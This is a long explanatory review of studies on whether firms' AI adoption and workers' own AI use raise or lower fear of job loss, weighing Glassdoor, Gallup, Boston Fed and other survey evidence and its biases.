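Surveys ask workers about AI directly, whereas reviews on Glassdoor, a website where people rate their employers anonymously, show who brings it up unprompted. In *Positional Technology*, Keum and Wang (2026) of Columbia Business School searched more than 12 million American reviews from 2008 to 2026 for 34 terms related to AI. Reviewers write about the pros and cons of their workplace separately. They also give their job titles, which the researchers used to place each reviewer on one of seven levels, from entry-level to senior executive.

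Senior employees mentioned AI more often than junior ones and spoke of it more favourably. The gap remained when Keum and Wang compared people in the same firm, year and occupation. With each step up the hierarchy, mentions of AI under "pros" rose more than twice as much as mentions under "cons".

Concerns about AI also varied with seniority. Directors and executives connected AI with strategy, innovation and productivity, while junior employees who listed it as a drawback were more likely to write about careers and employment. A language model estimated the probability that each sentence about AI in the "cons" field concerned careers. The average was 16.9%, and the probability fell by 1.1 percentage points with each step up the hierarchy. Over the six steps from bottom to top, the drop would be about 40% of the average.

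That is the study's closest measure of job insecurity, but it is a loose one, since a complaint about careers can be about missed promotions. Reviewers' seniority also affects the rest of what they write. Axios' *Worker confidence sinks despite positive labor market signs* (2026) reports that entry-level and mid-career employees on Glassdoor were more pessimistic in July 2026 about their company's prospects in general. Keum and Wang allowed for this by comparing the tone of sentences about AI with the tone of the rest of the review. Senior employees' sentences about AI were still more positive and less negative than their reviews as a whole would predict, at least in the "cons" field.

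It is unusual to have a measure of a firm's AI activity that does not come from the workers whose opinions are being studied. Keum and Wang built one from employees' reviews of their firms by counting how often directors and executives had mentioned AI over the previous three years. Where they had mentioned it more, employees below them later gave lower ratings to the leadership, the culture and the firm's outlook, and were less likely to recommend the employer. They also rated career opportunities lower, but that difference was not statistically significant. A worker afraid of dismissal would presumably mark down career opportunities first, so the result is better evidence of resentment than of fear.

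Comments about AI in these reviews have become much more negative. HCAMag's *Employee attitudes toward AI turn sharply negative* reports Glassdoor's own finding that 81% of reviews mentioning AI were positive in 2019, compared with 43% in 2026. Part of the fall is probably due to a change in who mentions AI. In 2019 it would have been mainly people who built AI for a living, and Keum and Wang found that mentions rose ninefold between 2021 and 2026.

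Axios' *When AI messaging outruns the implementation* (2026) describes an analysis of 4,278 reviews that discussed AI at large American companies in the S&P 500. Employees were more negative where executives' talk about AI had run ahead of what the company had put in place. If talk alone can make employees more negative, a measure of AI investment based on executives' statements will partly measure how executives communicate.

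Schulz's *Curse or Blessing* followed 509 large American companies from 2009 to 2020. According to the Journal of Management Studies, it measured AI adoption by how intensively managers discussed AI with financial analysts, and used reviews only to measure employee satisfaction, drawing on more than 2.4 million from Glassdoor. Satisfaction rose with adoption up to a point and then fell. This is roughly the reverse of Fu and Zhang's curve for insecurity, and it gives that curve some support from a much better design. But satisfaction covers pay, colleagues and hours as well as security, and the data end two years before ChatGPT.

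Glassdoor reviews have their own sampling problem because people choose whether to write them. Keum and Wang found no change in the seniority or occupations of reviewers between 2020 and 2026, which makes it less likely that a change in who writes reviews explains the results. Workers with complaints could still write more reviews than others at the same level of seniority.

### Who is left to answer

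Because of survivor bias, surveys can show lower job insecurity after a firm adopts new technology even if no worker feels safer. Suppose 90 of a firm's 100 employees rate their insecurity at 1 and the other ten rate it at 5, for an average of 1.4. If the firm automates and dismisses those ten, the average among the remaining 90 is 1.0, a fall of more than a quarter.

A rough calculation shows how much displacement would be needed to produce the Italian result this way. In the earlier example, 20% of workers in firms without new technology were above a certain level of insecurity, compared with about 15% in firms with it. If innovating firms also started at 20% and the technology changed no one's feelings, they would have needed to lose about 6% of their workforce in two years, beyond the share that other firms lost. All of those workers would have had to come from the insecure 20%.

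Survivor bias probably explains some but not all of the reassuring result in Italy. Most respondents in innovating firms knew of no dismissals due to machines, and Caselli and colleagues point to research in which workers at technology-adopting firms had more stable employment and faster wage growth. However, firms can shed insecure workers by letting temporary contracts expire, and coworkers may not count that as a dismissal.

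The same bias can't explain the result from South Korea, because it removes frightened people from the sample. The answers of any who left between rounds of questions would be missing. If anything, Jeong and Jeong's sample understates the insecurity in firms that invested. A similar argument applies to the Italian workers who knew of dismissals. They were more insecure even though some of the most vulnerable had already gone.

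Keum and Wang's data weakly suggest that people who leave a firm do view AI differently from those who stay. Seniority was more strongly associated with praise for AI than with criticism among current employees, but the reverse was true among former employees. Not all of the former employees lost their jobs, but a survey of current staff would miss this kind of difference.

### Which firms invest

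Firms do not adopt AI at random. A company with rising sales can afford new systems, and its employees have good reason to feel secure whether or not it buys them. This would produce the Italian result even if AI itself had no effect on how secure workers felt.

Caselli and colleagues' 2023 analysis has no direct measure of profits or sales. Their 2021 paper accounted for the firm's past employment trend, and new technology was still associated with lower job insecurity. This only partly answers the objection, because a firm's prospects can improve or deteriorate for years while its headcount stays steady.

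Selection could just as well have the opposite effect. A company that is losing customers may invest in AI to cut its wage bill, and its employees may fear for their jobs because sales are falling. A survey would then find more insecurity in firms that invested in AI, as Jeong and Jeong did, even though the falling sales caused both the investment and the fear. The mix of expanding and cost-cutting firms may well have differed between Italy in 2018 and South Korea in 2024. If so, both studies could be accurate about their samples without showing how AI affects workers' fear.

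Workers' insecurity may also affect whether firms invest. Workers who feel secure may resist new systems less, for example, which could make the systems easier to introduce. Caselli and colleagues say they can't rule out that firms innovate more when their workers are more insecure or when they are less insecure, although managers decided to innovate before the survey took place.

### One person answering both questions

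Except in the studies based on reviews, the same employee reported both the firm's AI and the fear of job loss. This can make the two appear related when they are not. Suppose a firm has 100 workers, all with the same AI around them, and 30 are anxious about their jobs. Anxious people watch for threats, so 60% of them notice the firm's AI, compared with 40% of the others. Then 18 anxious and 28 calm workers say the firm has invested in AI, so 39% of this group is anxious. Among the 54 who say it has not, 22% are anxious. The survey would show much more fear among workers who report AI investment, although they all work in the same firm.

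The bias reverses if contented employees rate their employer highly on everything, as seems to have happened in Fu and Zhang's data. Employees who rated their firm highly for AI also tended to rate their leaders highly (a correlation of 0.39) and to be more confident in their own abilities (0.36). Adding either rating to the model shrank the coefficient linking AI to lower insecurity from −0.120 to between −0.021 and −0.026. Most of the apparent reassurance may therefore have reflected general goodwill toward the employer or self-confidence.

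The way employees received the questionnaire could have added to that. Fu and Zhang distributed almost half of theirs through company personnel departments. Mao and Zhou contacted personnel departments, then had staff fill theirs in together on company premises. Both teams promised anonymity or confidentiality, but someone who fears dismissal might still hesitate to say so on a form from the personnel department.

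Anxious temperament is unlikely to explain all of Mao and Zhou's result. To produce a correlation of 0.37 by itself, a trait would have to correlate at about 0.6 with both ratings (0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36), which is very high for a personality trait and an employee's description of their company's technology. A trait that correlated at 0.4 with each would produce a correlation of only 0.16. Shared bias of this sort could plausibly account for a third or half of the relationship.

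Employees' reports of AI reflect their firms' investment to some extent. Keum and Wang found that reviewers mentioned AI more when their firm was advertising more jobs that required AI skills and when its annual reports discussed AI more, even after they allowed for fixed differences between firms. Researchers could average the reports of several colleagues and relate that average to each individual's fear, which would cancel out much of the effect of one person's temperament. Liu and Ye had enough data to try this, with nearly nine employees per firm on average, but they analysed employees individually.

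A delay between the questions keeps a passing bad mood from affecting both sets of answers, but an anxious person is usually still anxious a month later. Mao and Zhou measured replacement anxiety only in the second round, so their data can't distinguish employees frightened by the firm's AI from those who were already worried before it arrived.

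## Does using AI at work raise the fear?

American workers who use generative AI on the job see a greater risk of losing that job to it than workers who don't, and the heaviest users see the greatest risk. It is much less clear that using AI causes the fear. Worried people may take up AI to protect themselves, and struggling employers may push it on staff who already have reason to worry. When researchers in Britain randomly assigned people to work with ChatGPT, using it did not make them more afraid for their jobs.

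A firm's investment in AI could change workers' expectations by leading them to use it, because people who work with a tool learn what it can do. However, many workers use AI tools that their employer never bought.

### A two-year probability

Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, surveyed 25,146 Americans online in six quarterly waves from December 2024 to March 2026. About 7,500 of them used generative AI at work. The researchers asked respondents for the probability, from 0 to 100%, that they would lose their job to generative AI in the next two years.

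Workers put their risk of losing their job to AI at 20% on average. The average was 25% among those who used AI at work and 18% among those who did not. Some 40% of users and 53% of non-users put the risk below 5%, while 10% of users thought they were more likely than not to lose their job to AI.

As a forecast, 20% is very high. Hartley and colleagues cite the New York Fed's finding that workers in 2024 put their chance of losing their job for any reason within 12 months at 13%. At that rate, the chance over two years is about 24% (1 − 0.87²), so the 20% figure would mean that AI accounts for most of the job loss workers expect. Naming AI in the question probably raised the answers, as naming technology seems to do in Gallup's polls.

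According to a footnote in the paper, the researchers left the question about job loss out of the first wave, asked only people who used AI at work in the next four waves, and asked everyone from March 2026. This weakens the comparison between users and non-users, because the non-users' 18% comes from a single quarter, while the users' 25% may average more than a year of answers. If fear grew over that time, as it did in the Boston Fed and Gallup surveys, the gap in March 2026 was wider than seven points.

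The order of the questions may have had the opposite effect. In the earlier waves, users were asked about job loss just after confirming that they used AI for their job, which could have brought its abilities to mind. In March 2026 the question about job loss came first. The questionnaire also ended for anyone who had never heard of generative AI, so the 18% leaves out the people who were probably least worried about it.

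### Fear rises with hours of use

Hartley and colleagues' stronger result compares AI users with one another. Workers rated their risk of losing their job to AI 3.2 percentage points higher for each extra ten hours a week they used it, after controlling for gender, race, age, education and broad occupational group. The standard error implies a plausible range of about 2.5 to 3.9 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the result.

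The effect is moderate. The median user spent five hours a week with AI, so ten extra hours is a large difference. If the same slope held down to zero hours, those five hours would explain only 1.6 points of the seven-point gap between users and non-users. The rest would have to come from using AI at all, or from differences between the people who use it and those who don't.

The broad occupational groups also combine jobs with very different average estimates of risk. In the group for computer and mathematical work, software developers put their risk at 26% on average if they used AI, compared with 14% for data scientists and 12% for database specialists. Only 15 data scientists and 22 database specialists took part, so their averages are rough. Still, if developers use AI for more hours than others in the group, fear will be higher among people who use AI more, even if no individual's fear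 has changed.

Makridis found a similar pattern among frequent users in Gallup's data. But in a survey of public employees in several countries, *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026) reports slightly more concern about job security among non-users than users. Public employees are often harder to dismiss, which may be why seeing what AI can do worries them less.

### What fearful users do with AI

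Hartley and colleagues also gave AI users a list of 35 tasks and asked which ones they used AI for. They then split the users at the median level of fear. The table shows the five tasks most skewed towards the more fearful half and the three most skewed towards the less fearful half.

| Task | More fearful users | Less fearful users | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology design | 18.9% | 12.9% | +6.0 |
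| Speaking | 13.4% | 8.7% | +4.7 |
| Equipment maintenance | 9.6% | 5.2% | +4.3 |
| Mathematics | 14.3% | 10.1% | +4.2 |
| Programming | 16.9% | 12.8% | +4.1 |
| Critical thinking | 22.6% | 23.9% | −1.3 |
| Learning strategies | 17.3% | 21.3% | −4.0 |
| Writing | 33.9% | 48.5% | −14.6 |

With roughly 3,000 people in each half, the standard error of these differences is about one point, so most of them are unlikely to be due to chance. The difference is by far the largest for writing. Even so, twice as many of the fearful users used AI for writing as for programming.

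Hartley and colleagues conclude that using AI shows workers how replaceable they are. A programmer who watches AI write working code sees it do the central part of the job, whereas someone who uses it to draft an email gets help with only a side task. This would also explain why people are afraid even though the researchers' own analysis of job postings and layoffs found no statistically significant effect of AI, since workers would be judging by what they see AI do rather than by whether colleagues lose their jobs. *More optimistic results on AI and job markets* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes Hartley's summary that fear is greatest when "firsthand use reveals that AI can perform key tasks for their job".

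The task table supports this only indirectly, because the researchers inferred whether a task was central to the respondent's job from the kind of task instead of asking. Programming fits the explanation well, but equipment maintenance doesn't, since few people can have seen a chatbot do it. Writing is also more than a side task for some workers. Among the occupations that used AI most often for writing, lawyers put their risk at 11% on average, secretaries at 28% and marketing agents at 38%. The groups are small (only 14 marketing agents took part), but the averages fit the idea that fear depends on whether AI can do the part of the job that the employer pays for.

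The questionnaire asked whether AI had done the respondent's most recent task outright, made it quicker or only given advice. Under the learning account, the people for whom AI did the whole task should be the most afraid of losing their jobs. Comparing the three groups' answers on job loss would have been a more direct test, but the paper does not do this.

### Knowledge of AI and fear in Germany

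TU Darmstadt's *Those who understand AI better are more afraid of losing their jobs* (2026) reports on a representative German survey of more than 2,000 people, which the university ran with the polling company YouGov. Of all the factors the researchers examined, familiarity with AI had the strongest association with fear of job loss, as would be expected if workers become afraid by getting to know the technology. About 43% of people with very good knowledge of AI expected that it could soon take over their work.

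Peter Buxmann, who led the project, concludes that a lack of information is not the main source of the fear. That seems right, but the survey doesn't show that knowledge creates fear. People who produced digital output such as text, analyses or code were also much more worried than people whose work needed their physical presence, and the type of work mattered more than the industry. Software developers know a lot about AI and also do work that AI can do, so the effects of knowledge and exposure are hard to separate. A developer who had learned nothing about AI might be just as worried after reading the news.

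Another German survey project, reported by Marcinkowski, Lünich and colleagues (2026) in *Monitor Digitale Arbeitsgesellschaft*, found that use of AI at work rose markedly while job insecurity stayed low and general worry about AI replacing human work fell slightly. TU Darmstadt, by contrast, found that worry about job security had risen in every occupational group since 2025. These national trends are weak evidence about individuals, because the people who started using AI may not be the ones whose fear changed.

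### The Boston Fed's hump

In the Boston Fed survey, Bracha and colleagues asked workers how strongly they agreed that they felt more productive since AI was introduced. Holding income, location, industry, age, education and gender constant, they estimated that concern about losing one's job to AI was highest among workers in the middle of the scale and low at both ends. This complicates the idea that workers become afraid when they see AI do their work.

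| "I feel more productive at work" since AI | Share of the sample | Concerned about losing the job to AI | Facing new, unmanageable expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 47% | 6.4% | 2% |
| Neutral | 21% | 21.2% | 19% |
| Strongly agree | 6% | 6.1% | 9% |

The remaining 26% agreed or disagreed mildly. A habit of choosing the middle option can't explain the hump in concern, because the researchers didn't count a middling worry rating as concern. But few people strongly agreed that AI had made them more productive. They numbered fewer than 80 of the roughly 1,300 respondents in each wave, so an estimate of 6.1% represents about five worried people at most. Their concern was almost certainly lower than the neutral group's, but the exact figure is unreliable.

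Bracha and colleagues think AI doesn't easily fit into the jobs of workers who strongly denied any gain. These workers hadn't handed any tasks to AI, so they had little reason to feel threatened. Neutral workers had handed over some tasks without getting more done, and many faced demands they couldn't meet. The workers with the strongest gains had handed over the most tasks and probably spent the time they saved on more valuable work. About 14% of them were more likely to ask for a raise because of AI, compared with 3.1% of neutral workers.

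The workers who gained the most don't fit the simplest version of the learning account. They had seen AI take over more of their tasks than anyone else had, yet they were among the least worried. Learning that AI can do part of a job seems to frighten people mainly when they don't know what they would do instead.

### How fear can rise with use and still be low among the most productive

Hartley and colleagues measured hours of use, whereas Bracha and colleagues measured how much people felt they had gained from AI. Both results can be true if heavy use puts more workers in the neutral group, which worries most, than in the group reporting strong gains. For example, if 80 of 100 light users strongly deny any gain and 20 are neutral, about 9 are worried at the Boston Fed's rates. If 75 of 100 heavy users are neutral and 25 report a strong gain, about 17 are worried. The worried share nearly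 doubles with use, although heavy users who report a strong gain are as calm as light users who strongly deny any.

The surveys also measured fear differently. Hartley and colleagues asked for a probability, while Bracha and colleagues asked about worry. The most productive workers may rate the risk as highly as other users do but worry about it less. Nobody has yet asked the same workers both questions along with questions about hours and productivity.

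Two surveys by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have conflicting results on the most productive users. *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) reports a U-shaped relationship between how much AI speeds people up and how threatened they feel in their jobs, the reverse of the Boston Fed's hump. People whom AI had slowed down were more likely to feel that their job was under threat. Among everyone else, the sense of threat rose steadily with how much faster AI had made them.

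The results at the low end of the scale are easy to reconcile. The Boston Fed's strong deniers mostly hadn't given AI any of their work. Anthropic's respondents all used Claude, and those it had slowed down included artists and writers who feared its spread in their fields. At the high end, the results conflict. The Boston Fed's evidence has an advantage because its researchers asked directly about both productivity and fear. Anthropic's researchers had Claude infer both from open-ended interviews, so their result depends partly on what people happened to mention.

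Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) reports a result closer to the Boston Fed's. The company linked about 9,700 users' survey answers to records of how they used Claude. Users who more often handed whole tasks to Claude also thought AI could do more of their work, as the learning account predicts. Yet they were more optimistic than others about AI's effect on their pay and job security over the next year. Only 10% of all respondents thought they would probably lose their job in that time, and 38% of those, or about 4% of the sample, blamed AI.

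The respondents were committed customers, and 30% of them worked in computing or mathematics. People who like AI may hand over more of their work to it. Anthropic's result barely changed when its researchers allowed for how long each person had used Claude, but length of use is a rough measure of enthusiasm. Even so, the survey shows that people can see AI doing more of their job without becoming more afraid of losing it.

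### Putting people to work with ChatGPT

All these surveys compare people who chose how much to use AI. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to two groups. In July 2023 they recruited 1,041 working-age British adults with ChatGPT accounts and gave them three tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging how persuasive two texts were, and answering questions about a difficult passage. They encouraged one group to use ChatGPT and told the other not to.

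Afterwards, everyone rated how likely they were to lose their job to technology within five years, or to someone with better technological skills. The researchers had predicted that using ChatGPT would raise the fear of job loss, but they found no effect on either answer. The ChatGPT group was 7 to 10 points less likely to see AI as a threat to humanity or to want the government to restrict it.

The average included some subgroup results that went in opposite directions. Among people without a degree, the share who expected to lose their job to someone better with technology was 6% in the group without ChatGPT and 14% in the group with it. Among women, it was 13% without and 7% with. Differences between small subgroups often arise by chance, so these results need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

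The experiment is the best evidence against the learning account, but it is a limited test. Half an hour with a 2023 chatbot is very different from months of watching a 2026 system do one's own job. The tasks were also mostly reading and writing, which Hartley and colleagues link to less fear. With about 500 people in each group and perhaps a tenth of them worried, the study could also have missed a change of three or four percentage points. *Does AI change what people expect from government*, a summary from Haslberger's university, St.Gallen, acknowledges that workers may see more risk to their own jobs as AI improves and companies use it more widely.

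### When fear comes before use

Workers who feel their jobs are threatened may take up AI to make themselves harder to replace. Fear would then rise with hours of use, as Hartley and colleagues found, even if workers learned nothing alarming from using AI.

Aoki, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Expecting job replacement by GenAI*, tested whether predictions of job replacement affect workers' interest in using AI. They told one randomly chosen group of full-time workers in the United States and Japan that AI could replace 14% of current jobs, and another that it could replace 47%. Among Japanese workers who did not yet use AI at work, 75% of those who saw the higher figure wanted to, compared with 70% of those who saw the lower one. In the United States, 63% wanted to in both groups.

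Hartley and colleagues' respondents were American, so this is some evidence that self-protection doesn't explain their result. It is not conclusive, because the question was about jobs in general, not the respondent's own. Aoki and colleagues also excluded existing users from this part of the analysis, which would leave out the workers who had reacted to the threat most quickly.

Even when fear makes people want to use AI, they may not act on it. For *The Adoption of ChatGPT*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2024) surveyed 100,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that AI is likely to affect. Telling them what experts thought of ChatGPT changed their beliefs and intentions but had little effect on whether they used it. Employers' restrictions and the need for training often kept them from doing so. The study tests only whether people who want to use AI go on to use it, not whether fear makes them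 want to, because the information wasn't designed to frighten anyone.

### When employers push the use

Falling sales could cause both AI use and fear of job loss, just as they could cause both AI investment and that fear. An employer in trouble may tell staff to use AI to get more done with fewer people.

Hartley and colleagues raise this possibility in their analysis of layoffs. To avoid it, they replaced each occupation's actual AI use with the level they predicted from its tasks. But their estimate of how fear rises with hours uses the hours workers reported, so it is open to the same objection. The survey has no information on whether respondents' employers were growing or shrinking.

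Some evidence suggests that pressure at work contributes to the fear. In the Boston Fed survey, the workers who were most afraid were also the most likely to face unmanageable expectations since AI arrived. A software developer told Anthropic's interviewers that project managers had begun assigning harder work once AI was available. Such pressure can arise even at firms that aren't in financial trouble. Managers may expect too much of a tool they have just paid for, and employees who can't meet those expectations may fear dismissal, whatever they think AI can do.

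Hartley and colleagues also found that workers in occupations where AI could do more of the tasks put their risk of losing their jobs at 21%, compared with 16% in less exposed occupations. Pressure from employers can't easily explain this difference, because a firm can't raise an occupation's exposure score by making its staff use AI. But the difference doesn't show that workers learn about their risk from using AI either, since an accountant who has never used ChatGPT can conclude from a newspaper article that AI threatens accountancy.

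## Why would a firm's investment raise or lower the fear?

Employees often learn that their firm is buying AI before anyone tells them why, so they have to work out the reason from what managers do and say. Researchers have suggested four conclusions employees might reach, only one of which would make them feel safer.

### Four ways to read the same purchase

When an insurance company buys AI software for processing claims, its claims handlers may take this as a sign that the company is doing well and has money to spend. Armstrong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Automation from the Worker's Perspective*, cite several studies in which firms that adopted new technology became more productive and hired more people. If workers see the investment this way, fear should fall throughout the company, including among staff whose work the software can't do.

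The handlers may instead conclude that the company means to replace them. Fear should then rise mainly among people whose tasks the software can do, and hardly at all among the assessors who visit flooded houses. Dismissals should raise fear further, as they seem to have done in Italy.

The company may also give no reason for the investment. Some handlers will then assume it plans to cut jobs, so fear should rise even if it doesn't. A believable explanation should lower the fear.

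Finally, the company may expect the handlers to settle twice as many claims without giving them time to learn the software, and the handlers may fear being fired if they fall short.

| What workers conclude | Effect on fear | Who should react most | What should change the reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm is doing well | Falls | Staff throughout the firm | Signs of growth, such as hiring or bonuses |
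| The firm plans to replace people | Rises | People whose tasks AI can do | Dismissals, or a believable promise not to dismiss |
| The firm hasn't said what the AI is for | Rises | People who hear least from managers | A clear explanation |
| The job now demands more than they can manage | Rises | People without training, time or help | Training, time and help |

A growing firm may still want fewer people in some jobs, such as claims handlers at an insurer. Armstrong and colleagues describe two American factories where workers reacted very differently to similar investments. A toolmaker in New Hampshire introduced robots along with better-paid jobs that operators could move into, and some workers became enthusiastic enough to train their colleagues. An aerospace manufacturer in Ohio gave its robot a name to make it more welcome, but some machine operators thought it threatened the core of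 their work, and others found it slower than doing the job themselves.

Workers who suspect a plan to replace them are sometimes right. In the German survey behind *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace*, managers reported what their firms had done with productivity gains from AI. Of the firms with such gains, 40% had cut staff, 82% had improved products and removed errors, 70% had reduced overtime and 68% had created more challenging jobs. A firm could do several of these at once. Nearly 80% of firms using AI gave automation and efficiency as goals, so an employee could not tell from the official goal which of these outcomes to expect.

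Workers may also produce the data used to train the AI that replaces them. *Labor as Capital* reports an experiment in which some of 1,039 employed Americans watched a short video on how employers can use workplace data to train AI. The paper also presents a formal model in which it is rational for workers to hold back knowledge in response to that threat. In the model, giving each worker ownership of their own data can backfire, because every worker who sells weakens the others' bargaining position.

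### What theories of stress add

Most psychological studies of AI and insecurity rely on one of three general theories of stress. Threat appraisal theory holds that people judge whether an event endangers something they care about, and then whether they can cope with it. In this theory, the same purchase of AI software may look like an opportunity to a confident employee and alarm a colleague. *The effects of generative AI usage on employee knowledge behavior* treats generative AI as an ambiguous source of stress, because its ability to do knowledge work implies that it could take over an employee's job, even if no one has said so. This fits the idea that silence makes workers more afraid.

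The job demands-resources model divides working conditions into two kinds. Demands, such as a faster pace or a new system to learn, take effort. Resources, such as training, autonomy and a helpful manager, make the demands easier to meet. People become exhausted when demands exceed resources, and motivated when they have ample resources. Buying AI can add to both, so under this model the effect on workers should depend on the support that comes with it.

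However, researchers often use the model to describe how fear affects people who already have it, which can't explain where the fear comes from. *The innovation paradox in human-AI symbiosis* classes job insecurity itself as a typical demand. Matias and Pinto (2026), in *The rise of AI in the workplace*, likewise treat insecurity about AI as the demand and support from the organisation as the resource.

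Conservation of resources theory holds that people try to keep what they value, including income, skills, status and energy, and feel stress when they expect to lose it. When a firm announces an investment in AI, the workers with the least to fall back on should therefore be most afraid. Such resources can lie outside the firm. In Armstrong and colleagues' survey, the share of workers who expected new technology to help their job security exceeded the share who expected it to hurt by 20 points in Spain, 11 in Germany and 9 in France. The difference was one point in Australia and Britain, and in the United States more workers expected harm than help, by 5 points. Armstrong and colleagues point to stronger social safety nets in the continental countries. Poland's lead was far larger, at 49 points, so something other than welfare provision must also matter.

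All three theories can explain a rise in fear after a firm invests, so a survey that finds a rise doesn't favour one theory over the others. The theories give researchers less reason to look for a fall in fear. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) observe in *How does organizational AI adoption affect employees' job crafting behaviors?* that studies based on these theories have mostly treated AI as a stressor, a demand or a drain on resources.

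The theories also cover threats other than job loss. *Work Design and Multidimensional AI Threat as Predictors of Workplace AI Adoption* (2026) separates workers' fear of losing their jobs from their worries about status and about losing control over how they work. A promise of no layoffs might settle the first worry but not the other two.

### The Gallup Panel study

The most detailed evidence on management comes from the Gallup Panel, a randomly recruited group of American adults whom Gallup surveys repeatedly. Makridis used four waves between 2023 and early 2026 that asked workers how likely technology was to eliminate their job within five years. In most waves, 3% to 4% of all workers chose "very likely", and frequent users, who used AI daily or several times a week, were more than twice as likely to choose it as occasional users. The gap between the two groups was widest in 2024, at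 6.7 percentage points.

Workers who strongly agreed that their organisation cared about their overall wellbeing, or that they were treated with respect, were six to seven percentage points less likely to think their job was at least somewhat likely to disappear. The difference was mainly among frequent AI users. The link between frequent use and fear was 6.8 points smaller for workers who gave the highest rating for respect than for those who gave a lower rating, and 11.1 points smaller for workers who felt that the organisation cared about their wellbeing.

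These results come from comparing the same worker at different times. Makridis (2026) sets out the method for other outcomes in a companion paper, *The Organizational Transmission of AI*. With fear as the outcome, a model of that form would be

fear = a × use + b × care + c × (use × care) + controls + worker + wave

Fear is 1 if the worker thinks their job is somewhat or very likely to be eliminated and 0 otherwise. Use is 1 for frequent users, and care is 1 for workers who give their organisation the top rating. The number c is the difference in the link between use and fear when workers feel cared for, so an 11.1-point reduction means c = −0.111. The worker term removes the effect of anything about a person that stays the same, such as a gloomy temperament. The wave term removes the effect of changes that reached everyone at once, such as a run of alarming news about AI. Makridis reports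 that the results also hold after allowing for separate trends in each industry and occupation.

This kind of estimate draws only on people whose answers changed. There are many of them, since 43% of the workers in the companion paper who answered more than once moved between frequent, occasional and little or no use. But the average worker took part only 2.4 times, so each person's history is short.

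The results are less clear-cut in *The Sum of All (Workplace) Fears* (Makridis, 2026), the working paper behind the article. Frequent AI use was associated with an increase of 3 to 12.9 points in the share of workers who expected displacement, depending on the specification. The largest reduction for workers who felt cared for was 9.0 points, compared with 11.1 in the article, perhaps because the article uses a different version of the analysis. In the most demanding model that included respect, frequent use was associated with a 6-point increase. If the article's 6.8-point reduction for respect comes from that model, frequent users who felt most respected were no more afraid than other workers.

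A one-standard-deviation improvement in workplace quality was associated with 13% to 24% lower odds of reporting a greater risk of job loss. In early 2026, 19% of workers thought they were at least somewhat likely to lose their job. From that starting point, an improvement of this size would correspond to a share of roughly 15% to 17%, a useful difference that would still leave most of the fear.

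The study has a weakness as a test of whether a firm's silence about its plans frightens workers. In the companion paper, Makridis treats the answer "don't know or doesn't apply" as missing. Employees who have heard nothing from their firm may be especially likely to give that answer, and the analysis would leave out those who do.

### What changes when a worker becomes afraid

Makridis also compared each worker's state of mind in waves when they thought elimination at least somewhat likely with waves when they did not.

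| Outcome | Difference when the worker expected displacement |
|---|---|
| Employee engagement | 0.20 standard deviations lower |
| Burnout | 0.18 standard deviations higher |
| Job satisfaction | 0.19 standard deviations lower |
| Actively looking for another job | 4.1 percentage points more likely |

A fall of 0.20 standard deviations would move a worker of average engagement to about the 42nd percentile. Gallup uses "engagement" to mean how involved people are in their work, and asks them, for example, whether they know what their employer expects and whether their opinions count.

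The comparison rules out the explanation that some people are always fearful and unhappy at work, but it can't show that the fear came first. A worker who gets a bad new manager may become less engaged and more pessimistic about the job in the same month, even if the firm's use of AI hasn't changed. An exhausted worker may also struggle to keep up and conclude that the job is at risk.

### Calmer workers or safer jobs?

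Makridis concludes that managers shape how workers interpret AI, but the results would look the same if well-run firms cut fewer jobs. Suppose two firms each employ 100 frequent AI users and 100 other people. The first will cut 20 of the frequent users and 4 of the others, while the second will cut 4 from each group. Suppose also that everyone who will lose their job expects to, and nobody else is afraid.

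In the first firm, 20% of frequent AI users and 4% of other workers fear losing their jobs, a gap of 16 points. In the second, 4% of both groups do. If workers at the second firm also feel better treated, a researcher will conclude that good management reduces the link between AI use and fear by 16 points, even though no manager has calmed anyone and every worker has judged the risk correctly.

This explanation fits the finding that management mattered little for infrequent users. A firm that avoids layoffs would probably reassure frequent users more, because cuts connected with AI are likely to fall on people whose work AI can do, many of whom use AI frequently.

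Following the same workers doesn't solve the problem either. Someone who hears rumours of layoffs may start to fear for their job and also stop believing that the organisation cares, so both answers would change because of the planned cuts. To separate the two explanations, one would have to check whether firms whose employees felt respected later dismissed fewer people. Makridis couldn't do this with the Gallup Panel because it doesn't identify employers. It also doesn't record what the firms spent on AI.

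Gallup also sells employers surveys and advice on engagement, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that managers matter. That is no reason to reject the estimates, but the data don't fully support the article's advice to managers.

### Whether a clear plan helps

In the companion paper, Makridis examined whether workers agreed that their organisation had "communicated a clear plan or strategy" for bringing AI into its work. Only 15% strongly agreed in 2024, and the share has since risen to 26%. Workers who reported a clear plan were about 27 points more likely to use AI frequently.

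If a firm's silence about its plans makes AI stressful, frequent users without a clear plan should be worse off than those with one. Makridis found this pattern when comparing different workers. Burnout was 0.115 standard deviations higher among frequent users without a clear plan than among people who rarely or never used AI, and a clear plan offset 0.074 of this. But when Makridis compared each worker only with themselves at other times, the difference in burnout was too small to distinguish from zero. Much of the original pattern must therefore have come from differences between the people who work at firms with a clear plan and those who work at firms without one.

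In the stricter test, frequent users still gained 0.064 standard deviations more engagement from their AI use when they reported a clear plan than when they did not. Differences in burnout were larger among people who changed employers. For them, frequent use without a clear plan went with 0.272 standard deviations more burnout, and a clear plan offset 0.234 of that. But changing employers also changes a person's pay, workload and boss, and this analysis covered fewer than 4,000 responses.

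These outcomes don't include fear of job loss. The paper's evidence on fear suggests that clear plans explain only a little of it. Workers who expected displacement were 9 to 15 percentage points more likely to use AI frequently, and the association shrank only modestly when Makridis accounted for whether they reported a clear plan.

The question also doesn't distinguish between reassuring plans and alarming ones. Employees could report a clear plan at a firm that had named the jobs AI would replace next spring. Among the workplace practices in the survey, the best predictor of reporting a clear plan was having received meaningful feedback in the past week, so reports of a "clear strategy" may partly reflect having a manager who talks to staff.

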